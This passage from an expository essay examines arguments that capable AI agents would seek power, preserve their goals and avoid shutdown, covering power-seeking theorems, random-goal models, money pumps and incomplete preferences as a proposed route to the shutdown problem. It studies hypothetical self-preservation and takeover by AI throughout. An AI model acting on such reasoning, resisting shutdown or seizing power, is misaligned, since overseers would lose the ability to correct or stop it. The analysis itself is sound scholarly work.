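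Designers do tend to choose certain kinds. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a developer might reward an agent for the resources it holds at the end. Turner expects a trained agent to gather any resource with a positive weight in the reward, and to throw its resources away if all the weights are negative, which few developers would want. This is a better reason to expect resource-gathering than a count of arbitrary utility functions, but it relies on a fact about what developers want. In 2023 Turner added a note to his result about observations and actions, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", partly because it treats reward functions as the agent's goals.

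### Ways to give the theory content

One reviewer objected that Shah's construction is much less effective if we know a system's full counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would choose in situations that never arise. Suppose there are three possible histories, A, B and C. A system would choose A over B. Offered a coin toss between A and C or a coin toss between B and C, it would choose the one with B. No utility function fits both choices. The first requires U(A) > U(B), and the second requires

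½U(B) + ½U(C) > ½U(A) + ½U(C)

which simplifies to U(B) > U(A). So a system can fail to maximize expected utility even over histories. Shah accepted this point.

It is difficult to use in an argument for AI risk, though. If a history includes the agent's own choices, then getting A by choosing it over B is a different history from getting A in a coin toss. To compare them, we have to imagine giving the system a complete past, including decisions it didn't make. Shah's more practical reply was that the argument he criticized assumes only that a system is intelligent, and we can't infer from that what it would do in other circumstances. If we can study a particular system closely enough to find out, we are making a different argument, based on evidence about that system.

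The reviewer also pointed out that limited resources are everywhere. Even a bacterium searching for food has to use its energy efficiently, and expected-utility theory makes falsifiable claims about how it should do so. Shah agreed that the theory has plenty of content once we assume that something is a resource, that the agent doesn't care how it gets used, and that the agent does care about something it can get with that resource. These assumptions are often easy to make in a concrete case, but they already include the claim that the agent cares about something beyond its own actions.

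Another way to limit the theory is to consider only simple utility functions. Shah himself expects a system that contains and maximizes an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time. He thinks simple functions are particularly likely to produce goal-directed behaviour, and a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple. Physical limits also rule out some of the strange agents. A policy with an unrelated random action for every possible history of 300 yes-or-no observations would need a table with more than 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

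But simplicity does not exclude the twitching robot, which needs only a random number generator, or the agent that always picks an action starting with A, whose utility function ("1 for each action that starts with A") is very short. Turner made the same point about his own result. He noted that reasonably short utility functions can make any particular sequence of actions optimal, so he expected a preference for simple functions to change his figures but not his conclusion. Simplicity favours convergent drives only if the simple functions are about the world, such as one that counts paperclips. That seems likely for objectives that people write down, but it depends on people's purposes as much as on simplicity.

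### A model for agents that already have goals

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, agreed with Shah that the theorems don't imply goal-directed behaviour, but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed they did. On her reading, he claimed that any goal-directed agent must be an expected-utility maximizer, which makes expected-utility maximization the right mathematical model for such agents. On this view, they are worth studying because they are the main source of AI risk and perhaps also the most straightforward defence against it. She added that even this claim is empty without further constraints on the utility function, and that researchers should look for the right ones.

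This reading fits Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, which both begin with an agent that has a goal. It also means the theorems can't be evidence that future AI systems will pursue outcomes, because they describe only how such systems would do it.

Shah replied that, whatever Yudkowsky meant, readers of Yudkowsky's talks and essays got the impression that the theorems prove that capable AI will be goal-directed. Shah wanted to correct that impression, not to show that AI is safe. He thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents, and he already treated this as a separate argument when he wrote the original essay. He later became more inclined to expect powerful goal-directed systems, because reinforcement learning with large neural networks had come to seem more likely to him to lead to general intelligence. He still didn't think it was clear that this method produces goals.

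Shah and Kosoy disagreed more over whether people could do without such agents. Shah's example was Google Maps, which finds good plans for a driver to carry out and doesn't try to gain resources or protect itself. Kosoy answered that it works entirely within a model of roads that people gave it. A general system, she argued, has to build its own model of the world, and any sufficiently good model would include the fact that resources and survival are useful. She also thought it makes little difference whether a person carries out the plan, because a person who can't understand the plan is in effect an extension of the machine, and one who can understand it could just as well let the machine carry it out.

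Kosoy is right that such a system would know that resources are useful, but whether it would act on that knowledge depends on how it selects plans. A planner that ranks plans by how well they serve its user's stated aim, within limits the user has set, could know all the uses of money without trying to get any. A planner that ranks plans only by their final result has no such limits. Kosoy's point about incomprehensible plans applies to both, because a user can't check limits that she doesn't understand.

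Ngo's objection goes further than Shah's. In a comment on Grace's essay, he compared utility to health points in video games, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points in a certain class of games. Real people also die from too much damage, but nobody knows how to define a person's health points, and the theorems don't help. He thought the same was true of expected-utility maximization in real systems. Defining it by behaviour makes it apply to everything, and nobody has given a satisfactory definition based on what happens inside a system.

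Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, liked the comparison but drew a different lesson. He imagined a proof that doctors deciding whom to treat first would do best if they assigned each patient a number of health points. He thought this would be a great advance, even if the proof left the meaning of "damage" unclear. Ngo agreed that it could help doctors set priorities, but he would worry if they then tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible, because a healthy liver depends on its cells, tissues and metabolism. His analogy suggests that utility functions may be adequate for predicting that a goal-directed system will seek resources, but much less adequate for working out whether a given network has goals or how to build one that doesn't.

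### The missing premise

Even after these replies, the argument for AI risk needs another premise. A later commenter on Shah's essay divided the argument into two claims. The first is that outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason that the argument must supply. The second is that, if so, a highly competent agent will have the familiar dangerous drives. Omohundro's chess robot and the power-seeking theorems mostly support the second claim. Yudkowsky's theorems about coherence don't supply the reason needed for the first, since an agent can satisfy its preferences perfectly without having any about outcomes. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (Byrnes 2021) likewise distinguishes Yudkowsky's agents, which have preferences over future states, from Shah's, which have preferences over histories.

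The missing premise is substantial, because useful agents can also have preferences over histories. One writer gives the example of a trading program that cares only about profit, and a second program built from it. The second program's utility function gives 1 for copying the first whenever its next trade would be legal, and 1 for making no trade whenever it would be illegal. The second program therefore makes the same legal trades and skips the illegal ones. It maximizes its utility function as perfectly as the first does, and a large illegal profit would not change its behavior, because profit doesn't appear in that function. It would take more work to build, since somebody has to recognize the illegal trades.

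The example doesn't show that developers will build the lawful trader, or that it would stay lawful. A developer who trains a program on daily profits is selecting for results, and may get a program that cares about results. Grace argues that avoidable losses also give a system with conflicting preferences some reason to reform them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) claims only that systems that are already minimally goal-directed face some pressure of this kind. The twitching robot isn't minimally goal-directed, so it doesn't face this pressure.

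## What random goals say about a particular system

Suppose a system does care about outcomes, but nobody knows which ones it prefers. The power-seeking theorems describe what would serve most possible goals in this situation. People deciding whether to release the system want to know what it will do, and the theorems can answer that only with several further assumptions.

### How much power an agent would pursue

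Thorstad identifies two claims in Bostrom's thesis, which he calls "goal realization" (certain things would help an agent achieve most goals) and "goal pursuit" (many agents will pursue those things). The argument for AI risk needs a third, stronger claim, "catastrophic goal pursuit": many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things to the point that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Such an agent would have to care so little about people that it would accept disempowering them to get those things.

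Turner and colleagues' theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad uses the term "premise shifting" for the gap between these results and the claim needed for the argument. He points out that a tendency to avoid shutdown matters mainly if an agent is already trying to disempower people, because it then answers the objection that we could simply switch the agent off. The tendency gives no reason to think that the agent would try to disempower people in the first place.

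Turner and colleagues fill this gap with a conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad considers a possible argument for it, that an agent might need resources to keep its options open and to stop people from closing them. But getting rid of people also closes options, such as any that involve dealing with them, and an agent can value its options without valuing them above everything else. The tendency of optimal agents to seek POWER doesn't settle the question either, because POWER is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too, and we can't tell whether an agent's success would be bad for people until we know what it wants.

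### Choices under random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent will have desires, and that unless its designers take care, we should treat those desires as a random draw from all possible ones. He then asks whether the agent has a better than 1/n chance of choosing a particular act from a menu of n. This is a low standard, since with ten acts, one with a 12% chance would count as convergent.

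Gallow represents desires by assigning a number to each "world", meaning a complete way things might go from the beginning of time to the end. He draws these numbers at random, under three conditions. On average, every world gets the same number. Each world's number is as likely to exceed that average by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. And the numbers for different worlds are independent of one another.

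The worlds also include the agent's own choice. Suppose an agent that loves calculating digits of π considers pausing to use people's atoms for something else. A model that counts only the final number of digits leaves out the possibility that the agent would rather not interrupt its work. Gallow calls a decision "small world" if the same world could result from two different acts, and "grand world" if it couldn't. He thinks real agents face grand-world decisions, and notes that earlier formal work, including that of Turner and colleagues, usually starts from small-world ones.

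Gallow proves that, under his three conditions, random desires are as likely to favour act A over act B as B over A. This holds for any single decision, however complicated. If the agent has only two options, and one is to seize a power station, there is a 50% chance that it prefers that option.

If there are more than two options, some acts can be likelier than others to be the best, even though each pair is evenly matched. Suppose that the numbers follow a normal distribution, and that the agent can choose among three acts:

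- A leads to one world for certain.
- B leads to one of two worlds, with equal probability.
- C leads to one of four worlds, with equal probability.

C's expected utility is the average of four random numbers. Such averages tend to lie near the middle, so C is less likely than A or B to be the best act or the worst. A is the best act about 38% of the time, B about 33% and C about 29%. In general, the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. But Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision with n acts, each still has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts.

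This bias doesn't obviously favour anything on Bostrom's list. An agent can't easily foresee what it will do once it has become more intelligent, so improving its own mind may leave more to chance. A plan to wipe out humanity would depend on how people responded, which is also hard to predict.

Gallow does find a bias towards one item on the list, preserving desires. Suppose the agent will later choose between prizes a and b. It can keep its present desires, or change them now to desires that would make it choose a. Changing them leads to a world where it has changed its desires and got a. Keeping them lets it choose between two other worlds, one with a and one with b. If the strengths of its present desires for the three worlds are independent random numbers, its favourite is one of those two about two-thirds of the time, and then it keeps its desires. The timing problem raised by Southan,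 Ward and Semler doesn't affect this example, because the agent decides while it still has its present desires.

The same reasoning implies a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. In a game with ten prizes, one offered each day, the agent must either take the day's prize and stop or wait for the next one. Only one plan in ten takes the first prize, so an agent with random desires waits on the first day 90% of the time.

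Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that a bias towards further choices is different from a bias towards survival. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. The safe option leads to a single world, while pulling the trigger gives the agent a five in six chance of picking the best of several. So, other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to pull the trigger. It has no special aversion to dying, because its desires are as likely to assign a high value to a world in which it dies as to any other.

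Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He also warns that a bias towards a choice doesn't make that choice probable. A person who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

Some people reply that a superintelligence will pursue resources because it can get them at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply depends on an assumption about the agent's desires. His answer works for costs such as the interruption to the π calculation. It works less well for the time a theft would take and the chance of getting caught, since those depend on the agent's abilities as well as its desires.

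### Many plans with the same first step

In 2023 Gallow posted a draft of the paper online, titled *Instrumental Convergence?*, and Jeremy Gillen objected in a comment to how Gallow applied his theorem to sequences of actions. Suppose one plan is to make a million small changes to the world, and another is to improve one's technology and then make 999,999 larger changes. The theorem implies that random desires are equally likely to favour either plan. But we want to know whether the best plan of all is likely to begin with improving technology, and nearly every optimal plan could begin that way even if random desires were equally likely to favour either of any two plans.

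A small example shows how both can be true. A robot controls a slider that starts at 0 and has time for two actions. It can begin by nudging the slider one step left, nudging it one step right, or upgrading its motor. Then it pushes the slider left or right, by one step with the old motor or ten steps with the new one. This allows six plans:

| First action | Second action | Final position |
|---|---|---|
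| Nudge left | Push left | −2 |
| Nudge left | Push right | 0 |
| Nudge right | Push left | 0 |
| Nudge right | Push right | 2 |
| Upgrade | Push left | −10 |
| Upgrade | Push right | 10 |

Suppose we think the robot is equally likely to want the slider as far right as possible or as far left as possible. If two plans leave the slider in different places, the robot has a 50% chance of preferring each. But it upgrades its motor under either goal.

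Suppose instead that we follow Gallow and give each of the six plans an independent random number. Two of the six begin with the upgrade, so the upgrade is the best first action one time in three. A random choice among the three first actions would pick it just as often, so the bias is gone. The disagreement therefore depends on whether an agent that likes having the slider at 2 will probably like having it at 10 even more. Gallow's independence condition rules out any such connection.

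Several commenters objected to that condition, arguing that similar worlds share features, so an agent will tend to value them similarly. Gillen proposed drawing a random utility function over the history of the world, with a few standard actions for gaining technology and resources, and expected most of the resulting agents to gain them early. Gallow replied that one bias favours such plans, because there are more of them, and another disfavours them, because they are less predictable. He said he had no idea which was stronger. Gillen then suggested an environment without chance, in which improving technology doesn't change the number of available actions, so that neither bias applies. The slider is such an environment.

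Gallow also asked his critics which probability distribution they would use instead. His own was the most natural one he could think of for someone who knows nothing about the agent. It treats how much the agent values one world as independent of how much it values any other, which poorly describes any goal a developer would deliberately choose. But dropping independence means specifying which worlds the agent will regard as similar, and that requires some information about the agent.

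### Ranking options by power

Tarsney tries to identify exactly what is right in the claim that power is a convergent goal, using a model with fewer assumptions than a Markov decision process. An agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to one of at least three possible outcomes. It maximizes expected utility, which depends only on the outcome it reaches. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

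At each point in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries that it could bring about by following some strategy. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a larger set of lotteries, and considers four ways to define "larger".

Tarsney also distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose an agent with random goals has to choose between two positions, one of which gives it more power. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every probability distribution over goals that meets his conditions for ignorance.

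| Which position has more power | What Tarsney proves |
|---|---|
| Its lotteries include all of the other's, and more | Strictly convergent |
| Its lotteries surround all of the other's | Absolutely convergent |
| Its lotteries include a copy of the other's with some outcomes swapped, and more | Weakly convergent only |
| Its lotteries surround such a copy | Strictly convergent |

One set of lotteries surrounds another if the agent could take any lottery in the smaller set, shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, and still have a lottery in the larger set. So whatever the agent wants, it can get a little more of it in the more powerful position, which offers the larger set. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power may sometimes give an agent this kind of advantage, though he admits that the claim requires considerable idealization.

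Extra options don't always make a position more attractive. Suppose that outcome Z has a probability of 1/6 whatever the agent does. Going up gives X a probability of 1/2 and Y 1/3. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, one with X at 1/3 and Y at 1/2, and the other with X at 1/6 and Y at 2/3. Swapping X and Y turns the lottery from going up into the first of these two, so going down gives more power in the third sense. But an agent goes up if it prefers X to Y and down if it prefers Y to X, and under random goals these preferences are equally likely.

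Gallow objects that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is valuable by definition, just as free birthday candles are. Tarsney admits that his first results are elementary, but argues that they are informative because they bear on what an agent would give up. If one position surrounds another, any agent with a preference among the outcomes would accept some small risk of a bad result to reach the surrounding position.

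The first two definitions also cover some items on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually do nothing, which leads to roughly what would have happened if it had died. Surviving therefore gives it the one lottery it would get by dying, and typically others too. Similarly, an agent that acquires free information can ignore it and act as it would have anyway, so the information never shrinks its set of lotteries.

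This seems to conflict with the roulette game, but the two decision trees differ. Gallow's safe option ends the game, leaving the agent no further choices, while Tarsney's surviving agent still has choices to make. Tarsney's argument also treats being alive and idle as equivalent to being dead. In a grand-world model these are different worlds, and an agent might strongly prefer one of them.

Few real choices fit the first two definitions, since almost every action closes off something. A more flexible measure would give every position a score for power, but Tarsney proves that no such measure can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6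 each.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome wants the power to prevent it, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants the power to promote it. Tarsney's conditions allow distributions of goals in which nearly all agents are close to the first type, and others in which nearly all are close to the second. So we can't say which position agents with random goals would tend to choose until we know more about how their goals arise.

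This difficulty matters less if an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer can do better than that, whatever its goals. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good, because a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small change in expected utility.

Whether the agent would try to get such power depends on its alternatives. Suppose its best possible outcome is worth 1, and a failed bid for absolute power would leave it with 0.2. An agent that can expect 0.3 without making a bid should try if its chance of success is above 12.5%. The threshold rises to 62.5% if it can expect 0.7, and to about 94% if it can expect 0.95. Tarsney concludes that the result is informative about a superhuman agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, but relatively uninformative about agents in a world like the present one,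 where even the most powerful people can't control everything and seeking power means giving up things such as a quiet private life.

In Tarsney's sense, one agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. If friends order a pizza, and each would accept whatever toppings any of the others suggested, they all have absolute power over the pizza. Agents that want different things and won't give way do have to compete for power. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power for itself would also seek to disempower others.

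### Redrawing the off state

Splitting the cleaning robot's off state into three standby modes changed the result of counting outcomes. Thorstad's Dreamland example makes the same kind of change to Turner and colleagues' small environment, replacing the single off state with a network of states. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

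If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either of the other two regions, so the theorem implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal. Suppose Dreamland has ten states, the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, and we draw the rewards uniformly at random. Entering Dreamland is then best for about 76% of reward functions, whereas switching off was best for about 24% in the original environment.

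Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could remove the threat by giving agents a Dreamland to go to. Or they could say that an intelligent agent would notice that counting sheep in one state is much like counting sheep in another, and would value all the states about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply. But it means we can't predict what an agent will do by counting states, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown relies on such a count.

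A defender can save part of the argument by counting only the differences that matter to the agent. If the agent's possible goals distinguish many situations in the outside world but hardly any inside an idle machine, most of those goals will favour staying on. This condition may well hold for systems that people build to do things in the world, but it depends on what those systems care about, which we cannot learn from a diagram of states.

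The modeller also decides whether shutdown is permanent, as Turner and colleagues' comparison between actions requires it to be. In practice, people often switch machines back on. A patient robot would lose almost nothing by switching off if it knew that its owner would restart it a minute later with the same goals. If the owner might restart it with different goals, or never, the modeller would need to assign a probability to each possibility, and the robot's reasons to resist would depend on those probabilities.

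Chance also makes it harder to meet the theorem's requirement that one set of options contain an exact copy of the other. Suppose one door on the left opens 90% of the time, and three doors on the right each open 80% of the time. Swapping states can't turn a 90% chance into an 80% chance, so the options on the right contain no copy of the option on the left. Although the right offers more places to go, we can't use the theorem to conclude that most goals favour it.

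Loops are less of a problem because Turner and colleagues' result about long-run average reward allows for them. Thorstad leaves this extension out and says that, as far as he knows, the omission doesn't affect his argument. The 76% figure for Dreamland supports him, since it was calculated for an agent that maximizes long-run average reward.

### The goals a system could easily have had

Suppose that we have settled on the right set of states, and that most goals do favour staying on. Thorstad's last challenge is that this still tells us little about a given agent. In Turner and colleagues' environment, he imagines an agent with these rewards:

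(3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1)

The 3 is for being off, the 2s are for the two states that the agent can reach on the left after entering, and the 1s are for the two on the right. A patient agent with these rewards switches itself off. If we swap the reward for being off with one of the 1s on the right, we get (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), and the agent goes right. If we swap it with one of the 2s, we get (2, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1), and the agent goes left. Of all the ways to rearrange these eight numbers, about 19% make switching off the single best choice for an agent that maximizes its average reward, and another 9% make it tie for best.

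But the agent acts on the rewards it has, not on a rearranged version of them. Thorstad therefore calls the exchanges "motivationally inert". They would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with a rearranged version, for example through a slightly different design or training environment. If so, developers who trained many such agents should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. We can't learn from the theorems whether this is so, because the model doesn't include designers or training.

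Thorstad compares the agent to himself, deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. He gives helping a value of 1 and robbing −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have had those values. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping is the best option in only a quarter of the possible rearrangements of the four values, yet Thorstad is no more likely to commit a crime than before.

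The comparison shows that counting rearrangements is a bad way to predict the behaviour of someone whose values have a known history. It doesn't show that an AI system's values will have a similar history. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent agent could conclude that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity even if its moral learning and training data were far from perfect. As evidence that even current systems understand such moral questions, he reports telling GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

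This is evidence that GPT-4o can recognize a monstrous plan when someone describes one. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do while pursuing a goal over many steps, when nobody has asked whether its plan is monstrous. Thorstad made a similar distinction in his 2024 working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, where he wrote that we can't assume superintelligent agents will fail to understand why disempowering people is wrong, and that anyone who thinks the reasons won't motivate them has to argue for it. The claim that the reasons will motivate them also needs an argument.

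In the working paper, Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. In his view, the fact that we can rearrange a desirable reward function into many undesirable ones shows at most that designers need to use some judgement. We would need a separate argument to show that this judgement is hard to get right.

The usual argument is that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad grants that some misalignment is likely, but it could be minor, as in a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. He describes two kinds that might lead to catastrophe. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In rapid swamping, it values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of success would outweigh that harm. He doubts that the usual examples, which often involve very simple systems,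 show that errors will become this large.

Rapid swamping can occur without a large error in any single value. Suppose that an agent counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 and each paperclip as a gain of 0.001. If the value of paperclips adds up without limit, the agent would take control if doing so let it make more than a million of them, even though it gives humanity's disempowerment a million times the weight of a single paperclip. Whether a small error is dangerous therefore depends on its size, whether the agent's goals are open-ended, and how much the agent could achieve.

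Tarsney adds that, to judge risk, we may not need to show that power-seeking is very likely. A 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. So even a result as weak as Gallow's, that random desires are as likely to favour seizing power as not, would be alarming if an agent faced only that choice and its desires really were random. Tarsney doesn't claim that they will be. He says his argument leaves open whether future agents will predictably have values that make them averse to seeking power or make their power harmless.

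One commenter on Gallow's draft argued that the only non-arbitrary probability distribution over goals is the one that training actually produces. Gallow likewise concludes that we need empirical work on which desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any. Assuming random goals is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about how a system was made, but developers usually know a good deal about that. If a developer trained the same system a hundred times and three of the resulting systems resisted shutdown in tests, those tests would be better evidence about the next system than any count of the ways its rewards could be rearranged.

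## The reply from exploitation: must capable agents maximize expected utility?

Counting random goals predicts an agent's choices only if the agent at least approximately maximizes expected utility. The best-known argument that capable systems will do so is that an agent that doesn't can end up giving away things it values for nothing. Developers, competitors, and perhaps the agent itself have a reason to remove whatever causes such losses, so the systems that remain should increasingly resemble maximizers.

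### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome. An agent chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences obey four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
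- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other probability between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to having B for certain, and prefers B to some other gamble between them.

The delivery drone, with utilities of 1 for a parcel on time, 0.8 for a late one and 0 for a lost one, obeys all four axioms. Continuity means that it will accept some risk of losing the parcel to deliver it on time rather than late, and with these utilities it accepts any risk below 20%. A drone that refused every such risk, however small, would violate continuity.

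The theorem doesn't show that an agent loses anything by breaking an axiom. To show that, we need a money pump, a series of trades that the agent is willing to make and that leaves it certainly worse off.

### Money pumps

AI Impacts gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, and starts with an apple and a dollar. It pays a cent to swap the apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It now has an apple and 97 cents. After 33 rounds it has an apple and one cent. If it had refused every trade, it would still have the apple and the dollar. Decision theorists call its strategy dominated, because another available strategy was better in one respect that the agent cares about and no worse in any other.

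Agents that violate independence can be money-pumped too. Suppose an agent prefers a certain $100 to an 80% chance of $140, but prefers a 20% chance of $140 to a 25% chance of $100. The second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of getting nothing added to both options, so these preferences violate the axiom. Now suppose the agent has a 25% chance of reaching a final round and otherwise wins nothing. A switch sets the final prize to either $100 or an 80% chance of $140, and it starts at $100. Before the draw, the agent pays a cent to move the switch. If it reaches the final round, it pays another cent to move the switch back. Either way, it ends up with less money than if it had left the switch alone.

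An agent that foresaw its second choice would not pay the first cent, so exploiting a far-sighted agent takes a different series of offers. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson developed money-pump arguments of this kind in a 2022 book, but his arguments for the other three axioms assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

### Yudkowsky's version and Grace's

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky tries to explain why anyone should use expected utility, other than from academic habit. He argues that many theorems with different starting assumptions lead to the same structure. If an agent's choices don't fit expected utility, we should be able to find a dominated strategy it is following. He thinks no rival theory of choice has comparable support. The argument Shah was answering, that a very capable AI will look to us like a maximizer, comes from this reasoning.

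Grace defends a weaker conclusion. Shah had shown that any behaviour fits some utility function, but Grace replies that an argument can make some behaviour more likely without ruling out the rest. She also thinks an agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs as well as its behaviour. She imagines couples in two parked cars, one happily talking and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the disagreement ends.

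Her more realistic example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 version with morning classes, and later saves $1 by switching to a version that allows only evening visits. It now pays $6 for less than it had for $5. Someone could invent a utility function that ranks this sequence highest. But if the assistant really wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two.

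Grace suggests that under this pressure the agent might reform itself, its makers might reform it, or it might lose out to more coherent rivals. She expects a reformed agent to be a less conflicted version of what it was. An agent that sometimes gives ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes refuses to give fifteen will probably settle on a rate such as twelve, rather than start to value an elaborate sequence of trades for its own sake. It will also waste less, so it will push harder towards whatever it wants, much as a company gets more done if it doesn't keep switching between three chief executives with different plans.

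She doesn't know how strong the pressure is. People still make incoherent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though software might be easier to reform. AI Impacts gives four conditions that something like an agent would have to meet before it would reform itself:

1. It can detect the inconsistency, which may lie in a relationship between many preferences that it can't easily inspect.
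2. The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
3. The prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent. It might instead decide that the loss was fine, since each trade was an improvement.
4. It can change its own preferences.

### What the theorems leave out

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that Yudkowsky's family of theorems doesn't support even the first step. The argument requires a theorem showing that agents that don't maximize expected utility are liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley examined the theorems that people usually cite and found that none of them shows this.

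| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences that obey certain axioms fit expected utility | Any link between breaking the axioms and losing something |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that obey certain axioms behave like probabilities | Both of the above |
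| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive |

For example, someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain would pay 60 cents for each of two bets that pay a dollar, one on rain and one on no rain. They would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whether or not it rains. This guaranteed loss is a good reason to have consistent probabilities, but not a reason to have any particular preferences.

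A defender of Yudkowsky had already complained that critics often know only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and so misunderstand which theorems he means. Other theorems, such as the complete class theorem, don't take the agent's probabilities as given. This addresses the objection to assuming probabilities, but the complete class theorem still assumes complete preferences.

Shah replied to Thornley by proving that if an agent would pay a definite amount to move from any situation to any other, and no series of moves can return it to where it started at a loss, then its preferences contain no cycles. Shah noted that giving the agent a price for every move already assumes complete preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only rules out cycles and doesn't show that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah agreed. He didn't think other writers had made a serious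 error, since any summary of a theorem in ordinary words leaves out some assumptions, but he would rather they stated clearly that they are assuming the AI has goals.

### Gaps between preferences

An agent can violate completeness even though it has to do something when offered two things. Thornley distinguishes two ways of having no preference. An agent that is indifferent between two $10 prizes will prefer either one if we add a dollar to it. But an agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg came with a dollar. It then has a gap in its preferences. No utility function can represent this, because if the egg and the album had equal utility, the egg with a dollar would have more than the album.

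Such an agent is vulnerable to a money pump. It starts with the egg and a dollar, and may agree to swap both for the album because it prefers neither option. It may then agree to swap the album for the egg alone, for the same reason. If it makes both swaps, it has lost a dollar for nothing.

But the agent's preferences allow this loss without requiring it. The agent with circular preferences wanted each trade, while this one could refuse either trade without going against any preference. Thornley proposes that it never take anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg with a dollar, it won't accept the egg without one, so it keeps the album.

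He also shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which offers are coming and can plan ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule could make it act against its preferences only if it ruled out B for being worse than A and left C, which is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A, so an agent that planned ahead would have taken A earlier.

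Whether capable agents must maximize expected utility matters for the shutdown problem, which Soares and colleagues couldn't solve with utility maximizers. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. Such an agent would have no preference between shutdown at one time and at another, so it would have no reason to spend resources changing when shutdown happens. If capable agents inevitably fill the gaps in their preferences, the incompleteness won't last.

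### Pressure to fill the gaps

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies, so agents will tend to complete them. They represent such an agent as two people who share a pizza and who change it only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
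| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

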